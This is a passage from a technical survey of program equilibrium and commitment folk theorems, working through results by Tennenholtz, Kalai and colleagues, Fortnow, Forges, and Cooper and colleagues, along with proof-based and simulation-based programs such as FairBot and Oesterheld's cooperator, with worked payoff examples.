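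With three or more players, it may be impossible for all of them to minimax each other at once. The players who punish need a reward for doing so, such as a later phase of the game that they prefer to the one that would follow if they failed to punish. A punisher who always receives the same payoffs as the deviator can't be rewarded without rewarding the deviator too. Fudenberg and Maskin give a three-player game with identical payoffs in which the subgame-perfect version of the theorem fails. Abreu and colleagues prove that this version holds if no two players rank all lotteries over outcomes in the same way.

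A program game needs none of this because each player makes only one decision, when she submits her program, and the program will punish a deviator even if its owner would by then prefer it not to. Tennenholtz's theorem therefore sets no condition on how much a punisher loses by punishing, and it allows players to have identical payoffs.

An owner's threat is believable here only because we assume that programs are binding. If she could withdraw her program after reading the other player's, her threat would be no more believable than player 2's in the repeated game. Even with binding programs, she has to be willing to submit the threat. She loses nothing by submitting it if she is sure that the other program will pass her program's check. If she isn't sure, her own threat may harm her, as it does the two drivers who crash because their otherwise identical programs differ by a semicolon.

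### Payoffs that require taking turns

Repeated play can also reach payoffs that independent programs can't. Kalai and colleagues illustrate the difference with a game they call fight-or-relinquish.

| Fight-or-relinquish | Player 2 fights | Player 2 relinquishes |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 fights | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| Player 1 relinquishes | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

Fighting is better for each player whatever the other does, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to fight. The minimax value is 2, because a player can guarantee herself at least 2 by fighting and the other player can hold her to 2 by fighting back. If exactly one player fought, their total payoff would be 10 instead of 4, but the player who relinquished would get 0, which is less than her minimax value. No single cell of the table gives both players more than 2.

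In a repeated game, the players can take turns fighting alone, player 1 in odd rounds and player 2 in even rounds. If either fights out of turn, both fight in every later round. A player whose turn it is to relinquish gets 0, then 10, then 0, and so on, for a discounted average of 10δ/(1 + δ). If she fights instead, she gets 2 in that round and every later one. Taking turns is therefore an equilibrium if δ is at least 1/4. With δ = 0.9, the player who fights first averages about 5.26 and the other about 4.74, and both averages approach 5 as δ approaches 1.

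Players in a one-shot game can't take turns. They could toss a coin that both can see and let it decide who fights, which would give them an average of 5 each. Tennenholtz's programs can't produce this correlated lottery, because they randomise independently. If each program fights with probability p, each player averages

2p² + 10p(1 − p) = 10p − 8p².

This reaches its maximum of 3⅛ at p = 5/8. At that probability, both players fight about 39 per cent of the time, and neither fights about 14 per cent of the time. They share the full 10 only in the remaining 47 per cent. Kalai and colleagues give the same figure of 3⅛ for a variant in which players who fight also choose a style of fighting.

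Unequal probabilities don't solve the problem. If player 1 fights with probability p and player 2 with probability q, player 1 averages 10p − 8pq and player 2 averages 10q − 8pq. Player 2 must get at least 2, or she would deviate and fight. Player 1 can then get at most 4.5, when p = 3/4 and q = 1/2. So both players would prefer the shared coin toss, which gives them 5 each, to every equilibrium that Tennenholtz's theorem covers in this game.

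With a correlated lottery, the feasible and individually rational payoffs form a triangle with corners (2, 2), (2, 8) and (8, 2). The repeated-game theorem covers this triangle apart from the edges on which a player gets exactly 2. Fudenberg and Maskin simplify their proofs by letting the players see a public random draw in each round, but without the draw, players can still get arbitrarily close to the same average payoffs by switching between outcomes over time.

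In the one-shot game, a shared coin isn't enough, because the players also need a way to bind themselves to its result. In a correlated equilibrium, which the game theorist Robert Aumann introduced, a random device privately recommends an action to each player, who is free to ignore it. A player of fight-or-relinquish would ignore any recommendation to relinquish, so the only correlated equilibrium gives (2, 2).

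### The commitment folk theorem

Kalai and colleagues prove a commitment folk theorem for every two-player game with finitely many actions. It covers every feasible and individually rational pair of payoffs, including those that require a correlated lottery. They point out that these are the same payoffs as in the repeated-game folk theorem.

Players in their model submit commitment devices, which respond to each other but can't randomise. In the proof, each device has three parts:

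1. a description of a joint lottery over the outcomes of the game;
2. a number between 0 and 1;
3. a fallback action.

If the two devices describe the same joint lottery, they add their numbers and use the fractional part of the sum to select an outcome from the lottery. If the lotteries differ, each device plays its fallback action.

Suppose the players of fight-or-relinquish want 5 each. Both devices describe a lottery in which player 1 fights alone if the fractional part of the sum of the players' numbers is below 0.5, and player 2 fights alone otherwise. If player 1's number is 0.62 and player 2's is 0.71, the sum is 1.33 and its fractional part is 0.33, so player 1 fights and player 2 relinquishes.

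Neither player can rig this draw. If player 2 picks her number uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the fractional part of the sum is also uniform, whatever number player 1 picks. The same holds with the roles reversed. This technique, called a jointly controlled lottery, replaces the outside mediator who would otherwise have to toss the coin.

The fallback action is the punishment. In equilibrium, both players describe the agreed lottery, pick their numbers at random, and choose the fallback that holds the other player to her minimax value, which in this game is fighting. The table below shows what happens if player 2 follows this plan and player 1 tries various devices.

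| Player 1's device | What happens | Player 1's average |
|---|---|---|
| The agreed lottery with a random number | One player fights, chosen at random | 5 |
| The agreed lottery with the number 0 | One player fights, chosen at random | 5 |
| A lottery in which player 1 always fights alone, with fighting as the fallback | Both fight | 2 |
| No commitment, and fight | Both fight | 2 |
| No commitment, and relinquish | Only player 2 fights | 0 |

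The last two rows use an option in Kalai and colleagues' model. A player can leave the description of the lottery blank, and she then plays her fallback action whatever the other player submits. The other device can detect that she hasn't committed, but it can't respond to the particular action she has chosen. This makes commitment voluntary, since she can play the base game as if the devices didn't exist. It also ensures that no equilibrium gives a player less than her minimax value, because in a two-player game she can guarantee herself that much by declining to commit and randomising over her fallback.

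The secrecy of the fallback matters when the punishment has to be random. In Matching Pennies, for example, the punisher has to toss a coin. Tennenholtz's programs can toss it after everyone has submitted, but a player using Kalai and colleagues' devices has to toss it beforehand and write the result into her device. If the other device could react to that result, it would choose the winning side. Kalai and colleagues therefore allow devices to compare lotteries and add numbers, but not to respond to the fallback in any other way.

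This departs from games in which programs can read each other's complete text. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a player might instead choose a device that punishes any opposing device whose behaviour depends on her fallback. They also describe a cryptographic way to publish a random choice without disclosing it. For example, two parents in a custody dispute could sign a contract under which each submits a large integer that is the product of either two or three primes. One parent gets custody if the two integers have the same number of prime factors, and the other gets it if they don't. Each parent knows how many prime factors her own integer has, but on current assumptions nobody else can work it out until she reveals them.

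Tennenholtz's programs are more flexible than these devices, but his theorem covers fewer payoffs because he considers only equilibria in which each player submits one particular program with certainty. Kalai and colleagues let players choose their devices at random, which the jointly controlled lottery requires.

The proof uses infinitely many devices, one for every possible lottery and number. With finitely many, the players can still achieve every lottery whose probabilities are multiples of 1/n, for any n, which is close enough for most purposes. Kalai and colleagues show that, in games whose payoffs are rational numbers, a finite set of devices can achieve all the feasible and individually rational payoffs without approximation only if those payoffs form a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes. In fight-or-relinquish they form a triangle, so no finite set is enough.

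The same method works for more than two players, where it also allows harsher punishments. In the three-player game described earlier, players 2 and 3 can hold player 1 to 1/2 if they share a hidden coin, but only to 3/4 if they randomise independently. With commitment devices, they can add two hidden numbers and both choose L if the fractional part of the sum is below 0.5 and R otherwise. Player 1's device can't respond to the numbers, so she averages 1/2. The theorem therefore covers payoffs down to this lower threshold. Fudenberg and Maskin mention that punishers in a repeated game could also use a hidden joint lottery, but they follow the rest of the literature in ruling it out.

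### Programs that pay for computation time

Tennenholtz's programs and Kalai and colleagues' devices always halt. In *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (2008), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow allows any program, including those that never halt, but reduces a player's payoff the longer her program runs. If it takes t steps, her payoff is multiplied by δ^t, where δ is slightly less than 1, such as 1 − 10⁻¹². A player whose program never halts gets 0. If only one program halts, its owner gets the best payoff that her action could have given her, discounted for the time her program took.

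Fortnow's programs are deterministic, but players can pick them at random, as in the commitment folk theorem. In equilibrium, each player's program contains a random string of bits. The program checks that the other program is identical apart from its string and the swapped roles, combines the two strings bit by bit, and uses the result to select an outcome from the agreed joint lottery. Because the other player's string is random, neither player can bias the result by choosing her own.

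If the check fails, the program simulates the other program to find which action it chooses, then plays the action that is worst for the deviator who submitted it. If the other program never halts, neither does the simulation, but the deviator still gets a payoff of 0.

This punishment can be harsher than any in Tennenholtz's theorem, because the punisher knows the deviator's action before responding. In Matching Pennies with 1 added to every payoff, the winner gets 2 and the loser gets 0. A player who can toss a hidden coin guarantees herself an average of 1, so Tennenholtz's theorem covers only the payoffs (1, 1). In Fortnow's model, a player can randomise over which program to submit, but her opponent's program then reads the one she chose and predicts its action, so she gets 0 if she deviates. An agreement under which she wins one game in twenty, for an average of 0.1, can therefore be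 an equilibrium.

Fortnow's theorem covers correlated lotteries that give each player at least this lower guarantee. For each such lottery and any margin of error, there is a δ close to 1 at which some equilibrium gives the players the lottery's payoffs to within that margin. The match is approximate partly because the programs take a little time to check each other.

The theorem also requires that all payoffs be non-negative and that each player could in principle get more than her guarantee. Fortnow shows why the second condition matters with this game:

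| | Player 2 plays L | Player 2 plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays U | 1, 5 | 1, 4 |
| Player 1 plays D | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

Player 1 can never get more than 1, and U gives her 1 whatever player 2 does. Reading the other program would only waste time, so she prefers a program that acts at once. That rules out an agreement on the payoffs (1, 3), which the players could reach by tossing a coin between the top-left and bottom-right cells. Player 1's program wouldn't check whether player 2 kept to the agreement, so player 2 would always play L, and player 1 would then want to play U every time.

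Running the opponent's program can also create an equilibrium where the base game has none. Suppose two players each name an integer. The player with the larger integer gets $100, and if they tie, each gets $50. Whatever one player does, the other can almost always win by naming a large enough number, so the game has no Nash equilibrium. In Fortnow's model, each player can submit a program that names 1 if the other program is its counterpart, and otherwise runs the other program and names an integer one higher than its output. The two players then get almost $50 each, and a player who deviates gets nothing.

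### Players with private information

So far, every player has known everyone's payoffs. In a Bayesian game, each player has private information, called a type, and knows only how likely the others' types are. For example, a seller may know the quality of her goods, while the buyer knows only how likely each quality is.

Forges (2013), in *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment*, extends Kalai and colleagues' theorem to these games. Players submit their devices after learning their own types. The equilibrium payoffs are exactly those that are feasible, interim individually rational and incentive compatible. "Interim" means that each player judges her payoff knowing her own type but not the others'. "Incentive compatible" means that no player would do better by being treated as a different type. This last condition is new, and it is necessary because a device can't verify the type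 that another player claims to have.

With private information, repetition and commitment no longer lead to the same payoffs. *Bayesian Repeated Games and Reputation* (Forges and Salomon, 2014) shows this with a version of the Battle of the Sexes in which two players each choose c or d. Player 1's favourite action is c and player 2's is d. A flexible player gets 3 if both choose her favourite, 1 if both choose the other action, and 0 if they don't match. A stubborn player gets 3 from her favourite and 1 from the other action, whatever her opponent does.

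An efficient agreement would have two flexible players toss a coin to choose between c and d, a flexible player give way to a stubborn one, and two stubborn players each choose their favourite. But a flexible player may pretend to be stubborn. Let p be the probability that her opponent is flexible. If she is honest, she averages 2 against a flexible opponent and gets 1 against a stubborn one, so her expected payoff is 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p. If she pretends, she gets 3 against a flexible opponent, who gives way, and 0 against a stubborn one, so her expected payoff is 3p. With one-shot commitments, she does at least as well by being honest as long as p is at most 1/2.

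In the repeated game, a player who pretends to be stubborn and discovers that her opponent really is stubborn can abandon the agreement and guarantee herself her minimax value of 3/4, instead of getting 0 in every round. Her expected payoff from pretending is now 3p + ¾(1 − p), so being honest is at least as good only if p is at most 1/5. A player who has committed herself can't change her strategy after learning that her opponent is stubborn. For values of p between 1/5 and 1/2, the agreement is therefore an equilibrium with commitment but not with repetition.

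Forges and Salomon prove that, for a broad class of games, the equilibrium payoffs of the repeated game without discounting are among those that commitment can achieve. In this class, the players' types are independent, each player's type affects only her own payoffs, and the others can punish her without knowing her type. Some of these undiscounted games have no equilibrium. When players discount the future, an equilibrium always exists, but its payoffs are harder to describe.

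Incentive compatibility can rule out efficient agreements altogether. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022), in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, remove this requirement by letting devices disclose their owners' types. The disclosure is verifiable, so a player can withhold her type but can't lie about it. She can also make disclosure conditional on the other players' devices.

Their main example is a dispute over territory. Country 1 offers a division, and if country 2 rejects it, they go to war. Country 2 is either strong or weak, and only country 2 knows which. Suppose the territory is worth 1, a strong country 2 would win a war with probability 0.7 and a weak one with probability 0.3, and fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. A weak country 2 then expects 0.2 from war and a strong one 0.6. Country 1 can offer 0.6, which both types would accept, or 0.2, which only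 the weak type would accept. If it thinks the probability that country 2 is strong is below 2/3, it does better to offer 0.2 and risk a war. If country 2 is strong, they then fight, and the war wastes a total of 0.2.

A strong country 2 could avoid this by letting inspectors in. But the inspectors would also discover a weak point in its defences that country 1 would gain by attacking. Country 2 therefore keeps its strength secret and fights.

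With conditional disclosure, country 2's device can admit the inspectors only if country 1's device will give a strong country 0.7 of the territory and leave the weak point alone. Each country then gets 0.1 more than it would from fighting. Forges's theorem doesn't cover a division that gives 0.7 to a strong country 2 and 0.3 to a weak one, because the weak type would want to pass as strong. Here it can't, because the inspectors would find out.

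DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that, with devices of this kind, the equilibrium payoffs are exactly those that are feasible and interim individually rational. The players who keep to the agreement disclose their types to each other but not to a deviator, whom they coordinate to punish. Disclosure need not be conditional if a player can reveal only the harmless part of her information. If country 2 could prove its strength without exposing its weak point, it would do so whenever it was strong, and country 1 would infer from silence that country 2 was weak.

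The devices in this proof, like those in Forges's, check whether the other players are using the exact devices that the equilibrium prescribes. As DiGiovanni and Clifton note, these devices do not cooperate with any other device, even one that would have made all the same decisions.

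## Whether the result survives when programs need not be identical

If two CliqueBots differ by a single space, both defect, and the players get 1 each instead of 3. Barasz and colleagues point out that two CliqueBots also defect if they use different schemes for encoding text as numbers. A player could give her program a list of texts to cooperate with, but she would have to think of every suitable text in advance, and the other player's list would have to include her program's text.

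People who write their programs separately are unlikely to produce the same text. Several researchers have therefore designed programs that check what the other program does instead of comparing texts. A program can search for a proof about its opponent's behaviour, or run its opponent and look at the result. In both cases each program's action depends on the other's, so it isn't obvious whether the programs reach any action, or how many of Tennenholtz's equilibria they can sustain.

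### Programs that search for proofs

Barasz and colleagues describe FairBot, a program that cooperates if it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. It searches for proofs in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Programs can be encoded as numbers, called Gödel numbers, so these axioms can be used to prove facts about programs. If the axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

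What two FairBots do is harder to see. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so one might expect both searches to go round in circles and fail. In fact both succeed, as Vladimir Slepnev showed in an unpublished draft. His argument uses Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic:

If the axioms prove "if P is provable, then P", they also prove P.

Suppose the two FairBots have different texts. Let A be the statement that program 1 cooperates with program 2, and B the statement that program 2 cooperates with program 1.

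1. Program 2 cooperates if it finds a proof of A. The axioms can establish this from its source code, so they prove "if A is provable, then B".
2. In the same way, they prove "if B is provable, then A".
3. Anyone with a proof of "A and B" has a proof of A and a proof of B. Combining this with steps 1 and 2, the axioms prove "if 'A and B' is provable, then A and B".
4. By Löb's theorem, the axioms prove "A and B".
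5. Each program's search therefore finds a proof that the other cooperates, and both cooperate.

Löb's theorem assumes that P follows from its own provability, and concludes P. Its short proof uses a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then P", constructed with the same kind of self-reference that lets a program contain a description of itself. Suppose L is provable. Then "L is provable" is also provable, because the axioms can verify any particular proof. Together, these two facts give a proof of P, so P is true by the theorem's assumption. This reasoning shows that if L is provable, then P, which is what L states, so L now has a proof. The axioms can verify that proof too, and P follows.

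A pair of FairBots is an equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma. A player who submits a program that defects gets 1, because the other player's FairBot also defects, and no program that cooperates can earn her more than 3. The argument uses only what the programs do, so the players can write them in different programming languages. They can even use different axioms, if both sets are strong enough to carry out the steps above. A working FairBot can only search for proofs up to some maximum length, but Barasz and colleagues note that the result still holds if the maximum is high enough.

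The five steps do not depend on the Prisoner's Dilemma. In any two-player game, each program could play its part of a target profile if it finds a proof that the other program will play its part, and otherwise play a punishment strategy. Steps 1 to 5 then show that both programs play the target profile. If a player submits a program that does not play its part, the other program finds no proof and punishes her. Proof-based programs can therefore sustain every outcome enforceable in Rubinstein's sense, including unequal ones.

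With more than two players, a failed proof search doesn't identify who deviated. If player 1 deviates, the programs of players 2 and 3 may both abandon the target, and each then fails to find a proof about the other as well as about player 1. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* observes that none of the robust approaches known in 2022 was enough to prove Tennenholtz's theorem for games with an arbitrary number of players.

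### Cooperating unless there is proof of defection

Duclaux and colleagues refer to FairBot as DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". If we swap "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere in its source code, we get CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Critch and colleagues had left open the question of what happens when the two programs play each other.

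Duclaux and colleagues solve the match between DupocBot and CupodBot for programs that search for proofs up to the same length, in a proof system that they specify. Their system treats "cooperate" and "defect" as interchangeable symbols, so swapping them throughout a valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length. As a result, either both programs' searches succeed or both fail, and in each case the programs take opposite actions. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must defect and earn 5, while CupodBot cooperates and earns 0.

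By the same swap, two CupodBots defect against each other when their searches are long enough, because two DupocBots cooperate under that condition. Each CupodBot then gets a payoff of 1, even though CupodBot cooperates by default and so looks more generous than DupocBot. Löb's theorem implies that both programs in such a pair find the proof they search for, and CupodBot searches for a proof that its opponent defects.

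### Programs that run their opponents

Proofs about a program are practical only if its code is easy to analyse. Cooper and colleagues point out that it may be impossible to prove anything useful about the output of a large neural network, even though it is still possible to run one. But if two copycat programs each run the other to choose a move, neither ever halts.

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, removes this obstacle by adding randomness. His program cooperates immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise it runs the opponent's program, with its own text as the input, and copies the resulting action. When two such programs meet, they may run each other repeatedly, but each run has a chance ε of ending the chain. The last run cooperates and every earlier run copies that action, so both players' programs cooperate with probability 1.

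Let N be the expected number of runs, counting the original one. There is always at least one run, and with probability 1 − ε it starts another, from which point the expected number is again N. So

N = 1 + (1 − ε)N, which gives N = 1/ε.

With ε = 0.01, a program needs 100 runs on average. A larger ε saves computing time but makes the program easier to exploit, since it cooperates with probability ε even against a program that always defects.

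To see how large ε can be, suppose player 2 submits this program in the Prisoner's Dilemma and player 1 deviates to a program that defects against it with probability d. Player 2's program defects only if it runs player 1's program and that run defects, which has probability e = (1 − ε)d. The simulated run and the real one use separate random numbers, so the two players' actions are independent. Player 1's average payoff is

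3 + 2d − 3e − de = 3 − (1 − 3ε)d − (1 − ε)d².

If ε is at most 1/3, neither subtracted term is negative, so she can't get more than 3. If ε is larger than 1/3, the term in d adds to her payoff. For small d it outweighs the term in d², so she profits by defecting occasionally. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium if and only if ε is at most 1/3.

A program that always defects earns 1 + 4ε, which exceeds 3 only if ε is above 1/2. Defecting less often can be profitable at a smaller ε, so considering only programs that always defect would give the wrong limit. With ε = 0.4, for example, player 1 gets 2.6 by always defecting but about 3.017 by defecting one time in six. Frequent defection is less profitable because both players then often defect at once. Player 1's defection alone raises her payoff by 2, and player 2's alone lowers it by 3. If these effects added up, mutual defection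 would give her 2, but she gets only 1.

Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, the strategy in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that begins by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. A player who defects once against tit for tat and then returns to cooperation gains 2 in that round and loses 3 in the next, so she has no reason to defect if the discount factor δ is at least 2/3. If we read 1 − ε as the discount factor, this is the same as the condition for Oesterheld's program, that ε is at most 1/3.

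### Whether different designs cooperate with each other

A program that tolerates small changes to its opponent's text might still fail against an opponent that works on a different principle. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* tests four designs against each other in the Prisoner's Dilemma. These include FairBot, Oesterheld's simulation-based program, and CIMCIC, which cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply its opponent's.

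The remaining design is PrudentBot, which Barasz and colleagues devised because FairBot cooperates even with a program that always cooperates, and so earns 3 instead of 5. Like FairBot, PrudentBot requires a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, but it also requires a proof that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. FairBot passes this second test, but an unconditional cooperator does not. To prove that FairBot passes, PrudentBot needs the extra axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. FairBot defects against a defector only because there is no proof that the defector cooperates, and if Peano arithmetic were inconsistent, it would prove everything, including that.

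All four designs cooperate with one another, with one qualification about PrudentBot. For example, when FairBot plays the simulation-based program, FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that the other program cooperates. The other program is certain to cooperate if FairBot does, because it either cooperates at once or copies FairBot's move. Löb's theorem again lets us combine these two facts into a proof that both cooperate.

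The simulation-based program cooperates with probability ε against a program that always defects, so it would fail PrudentBot's extra test. The note relaxes the test to require only that the opponent defect against that program with probability at least θ. PrudentBot and the simulation-based program then cooperate if θ is at most 1 − ε. With ε = 0.1 and θ = 0.95, PrudentBot would defect and earn 1.4 on average, while its opponent would earn 0.9.

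CliqueBot cooperates with none of the four. In the note's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a lone defector gets 4 instead of 5, which raises the limit on ε from 1/3 to 2/3. With those payoffs, the effects of the two players' defections are additive, so occasional defection is no more tempting than constant defection.

These results are encouraging for two people who both want mutual cooperation but choose different ways to get it. However, they cover only one outcome of one game, while Tennenholtz's theorem covers all feasible and individually rational payoffs of every finite game.

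### Simulating a whole repeated game

Oesterheld's program halts because each run starts at most one other run. With two opponents, it would have to run both, and each of those runs might start two more. If every run starts two others with probability 1 − ε, the probability h that the process ever ends satisfies h = ε + (1 − ε)h². For ε below 1/2, this gives h = ε/(1 − ε). With ε = 0.1, the programs would halt only about 11 per cent of the time.

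Each program could instead run the program of one opponent chosen at random. This is enough in a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting punishes everyone else, but Cooper and colleagues give a game in which it fails. Players 2 and 3 each choose whether to cooperate, which adds 3 to every player's payoff, or defect, which adds 8 to the defector's payoff only. Player 1 can do nothing, move 3 from player 2 to player 3, or move 3 from player 3 to player 2. If players 2 and 3 cooperate and player 1 does nothing, each player gets 6.

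A defector in this game gains 5. If player 3 defects, player 2 can punish it by defecting, which lowers player 3's payoff by only 3, so player 1 has to lower it by another 3. But if player 1's program runs player 2's program and finds that it defects, player 2 may be defecting only to punish player 3. Player 1 can't tell whom to punish without knowing who defected first.

Cooper and colleagues' programs solve this by reconstructing an entire history of play. Each program reads a sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1 and counts how many of them come before the first number below ε. Suppose that ε is 0.2 and the sequence begins 0.71, 0.45, 0.12. The count is 2, so the program simulates two rounds before it acts:

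1. It runs all the programs, including itself, on the sequence starting from 0.12. Their count is 0, so they simulate nothing and make their opening moves.
2. It runs them all again on the sequence starting from 0.45. Their count is 1, so they respond to the opening moves.
3. It applies its strategy for the repeated game to these two rounds. The result is its action in the real game.

A program can't detect how many numbers another program has removed from the front of the sequence it receives, so it can't behave well in simulations and then defect when the outcome is real. Players in a repeated game that ends after each round with probability ε are in the same position, since they never know whether the current round is the last.

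A player's expected payoff in the program game also equals her discounted average payoff in the corresponding repeated game with δ = 1 − ε. Only the last round of the program game determines payoffs, and round t is last with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), which is its weight in the discounted average.

This equality requires every program to read the same random sequence, so that they all stop at the same round. With shared randomness, Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for any number of players. For small enough ε, it covers all payoffs that are feasible with correlated lotteries and give each player strictly more than her minimax value. In fight-or-relinquish, for example, player 1's program can fight when the count is even and relinquish when it is odd, while player 2's program does the opposite. Exactly one player then fights, and both get the same average payoffs as they would by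 taking turns in the repeated game.

If every program is run at every level, the number of runs at least doubles with each extra round. For ε below 1/2, the expected running time is then infinite, even though the programs are certain to halt. But most of these runs are repeats. If the programs store and reuse each result, the expected time is finite and grows only as a power of 1/ε.

If there is no public random sequence, the owners could create one by the method of the commitment folk theorem. Each would put a random string into her program, and the programs would combine the strings. But finite strings allow only finitely many rounds, and a program that could detect the last possible round could rule out being in a simulation and safely defect. Cooper and colleagues expect this loophole to be very hard to exploit when the strings are long, but they don't prove it.

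### Three pirates

Without shared randomness, each program draws its own sequence and stops at its own round. Cooper and colleagues illustrate the problem with a game in which three pirates have 30 gold pieces. If all three cooperate, each gets 10. Pirates who defect try to run off with 14 each, but only the first two defectors in numerical order succeed, and everyone else gets nothing. A pirate can also hire a lawyer. If at least two pirates do so, everyone gets 9, whatever the third pirate does. If only one does, the lawyer has no effect, except that the pirate who hired him pays 1 if nobody defects. The table gives pirate 1's payoffs when she cooperates or defects.

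| What pirates 2 and 3 do | Pirate 1 cooperates | Pirate 1 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 10 | 14 |
| One cooperates, one hires a lawyer | 10 | 14 |
| Both hire lawyers | 9 | 9 |
| At least one defects | 0 | 14 |

The other two pirates can hurt a defecting pirate 1 only if both hire lawyers. Tennenholtz's programs can do this without randomness. They detect any change in her program's text with certainty, so she gets 9 if she deviates, and the payoffs (10, 10, 10) are an equilibrium.

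Cooper and colleagues' programs also sustain these payoffs if they share a random sequence. Each program cooperates until someone deviates, then hires a lawyer in every later round. A pirate who defects gains at most 4 in one round and loses at least 1 in each later round. The expected number of later rounds is (1 − ε)/ε, which is at least 4 when ε is at most 1/5, so defecting doesn't raise her expected payoff.

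Now suppose that the programs have only separate random sequences and that all of them cooperate. Pirate 1 can profit by submitting a program that reads one extra random number, the one immediately after the number that ended its count, and defects if this extra number is below q. When another pirate's program simulates several rounds, it removes numbers from the front of its sequence, but the extra number stays the same in all of them. Pirate 1's program therefore defects in every simulated round or in none. With probability 1 − q, another pirate's program finds a history of perfect cooperation and has to cooperate.

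With q = 3/4, pirate 1 really defects three-quarters of the time, and each of the other programs detects a deviation at most three-quarters of the time. These events are independent, because the three programs use separate sequences. Suppose first that the others respond to a deviation by hiring lawyers. Both do so with probability 9/16, and pirate 1 then gets 9. Otherwise she gets 14 if she defects and 10 if she cooperates, for an average of 13. Overall she averages

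9/16 × 9 + 7/16 × 13 = 10.75.

If they respond by defecting, she still gets 14 whenever she defects. When she cooperates, she gets 10 only if neither of the others has detected anything, which has probability 1/16. Her average is then

3/4 × 14 + 1/4 × 1/16 × 10 ≈ 10.66.

Cooper and colleagues show that no mixture of the two responses lowers the deviating player's payoff any further. She earns more than 10 either way, so mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium for these programs.

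### Payoffs that add up

The pirates fail because one lawyer is useless without the other, and programs with separate random sequences can't reliably act together. This inability to coordinate doesn't matter in games with additively separable payoffs, where each player's payoff is a sum of terms that each depend on one player's action. A player's expected payoff then depends on how often each player takes each action, not on which actions occur together.

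For such games, Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem without shared randomness. It covers all payoffs that the players can reach with independent lotteries and that give each player strictly more than her minimax value. In their game with transfers, for example, player 1 takes 3 from whichever player defected first, and players 2 and 3 defect if anyone has defected. If player 2 defects with probability q, she gains 5q. Each of the other programs detects this with probability at least (1 − ε)q, so she loses at least 6(1 − ε)q, and she gains nothing overall by deviating if ε is at most 1/6.

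The usual Prisoner's Dilemma is not additively separable, since a player's payoffs from mutual cooperation and mutual defection total 4 (3 + 1), while those from defecting alone and cooperating alone total 5 (5 + 0). Oesterheld's program still sustains mutual cooperation there. Separability guarantees that the theorem holds, but simulation can also succeed in some games without it.

### The limit for all simulation-based programs

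In some games, a cleverer program does better than the ones Cooper and colleagues designed. In one of their examples, player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2. If she sends it, the money doubles, and player 2 can keep all $6 or return $4.

| Trust game | Player 2 keeps everything | Player 2 returns $4 |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 keeps the $3 | 3, 0 | 3, 0 |
| Player 1 sends the $3 | 0, 6 | 4, 2 |

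Suppose the target is for player 1 to send the money and player 2 to return $4, and suppose player 1's program runs player 2's program once and sends the money only if that run returns $4. If player 2's program is greedy with probability q, its owner averages

(1 − q)(2 + 4q) = 2 + 2q − 4q².

With q = 1/4 she gets 2.25, so she gains by being greedy occasionally. But if player 1's program runs hers twice, with separate random numbers, and sends the money only if both runs return $4, player 2 averages

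(1 − q)²(2 + 4q) = 2 − 6q² + 4q³,

which is never more than 2. The target is then an equilibrium. This works because player 2 can submit a program that always returns $4 and runs nothing itself, so player 1's program can sample it repeatedly without starting an endless chain.

No such improvement solves the pirates' problem. Cooper and colleagues consider every program that uses its opponents' texts only to run them, except those that punish a deviator by refusing to halt. Each program has a depth, the number of levels of nested runs it starts, which can vary with its random numbers. A program can detect only what the others do at smaller depths than its own, and Cooper and colleagues use this fact to find a deviation that the other pirates detect too rarely.

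Suppose some set of these programs sustained (10, 10, 10) in equilibrium without shared randomness. Let t be the largest depth that pirate 1's program reaches or exceeds with probability at least 3/4, and let her deviate by defecting whenever her program's depth is t or more. If the others punish her by defecting, she gets at least 3/4 × 14 = 10.5, which is more than the 10 she gets in equilibrium, so they have to hire lawyers to deter her.

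Write p for the probability that she defects and r for the probability that pirate 2's program detects it. Even if pirate 3 always hires a lawyer, she gains 4 when she defects undetected by pirate 2, and loses 1 when pirate 2 hires the second lawyer. To deter her, r must therefore be at least 4p(1 − r), or equivalently

r ≥ 4p/(1 + 4p).

Since p is at least 3/4, r is also at least 3/4. Pirate 2's program can detect the deviation only at depth t + 1 or deeper, so it must reach that depth with probability at least 3/4.

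Now let pirate 2 defect whenever his program's depth is t + 1 or more. By the same reasoning, pirate 1's program must reach depth t + 2 with probability at least 3/4. But t was the largest depth for which this was true, so no such equilibrium exists.

Tennenholtz's theorem covers the payoffs (10, 10, 10), which simulation-based programs without shared randomness can't sustain. Nobody has worked out exactly which payoffs these programs can sustain. For two players, Cooper and colleagues show that their impossibility argument doesn't rule out a broad class of efficient outcomes, but they don't know whether such programs can sustain them all.

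### Robust programs still need a target

Programs that use proofs or simulations need not depend on their opponent's exact text, but their owners still have to choose which outcome to aim for. FairBot and Oesterheld's program both aim for mutual cooperation because their designers wrote that goal into them. With shared randomness, Cooper and colleagues' programs can sustain payoffs of (3, 3) in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but with a different strategy they can also sustain (1.1, 4.2), which gives player 2 nearly four times as much as player 1.

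Chicken has the same ambiguity. Suppose player 2 wants the payoffs (3, 3), so her program swerves if it can prove that player 1 will swerve and otherwise dares. Player 1 wants (4, 1), so his program dares if player 2 swerves and also dares, as a punishment, if she doesn't. Each program is part of an equilibrium that still holds if the program is rewritten in any way that provably leaves its behaviour unchanged. But when these two programs play each other, both players dare and get 0.

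## How an unfair outcome can be an equilibrium

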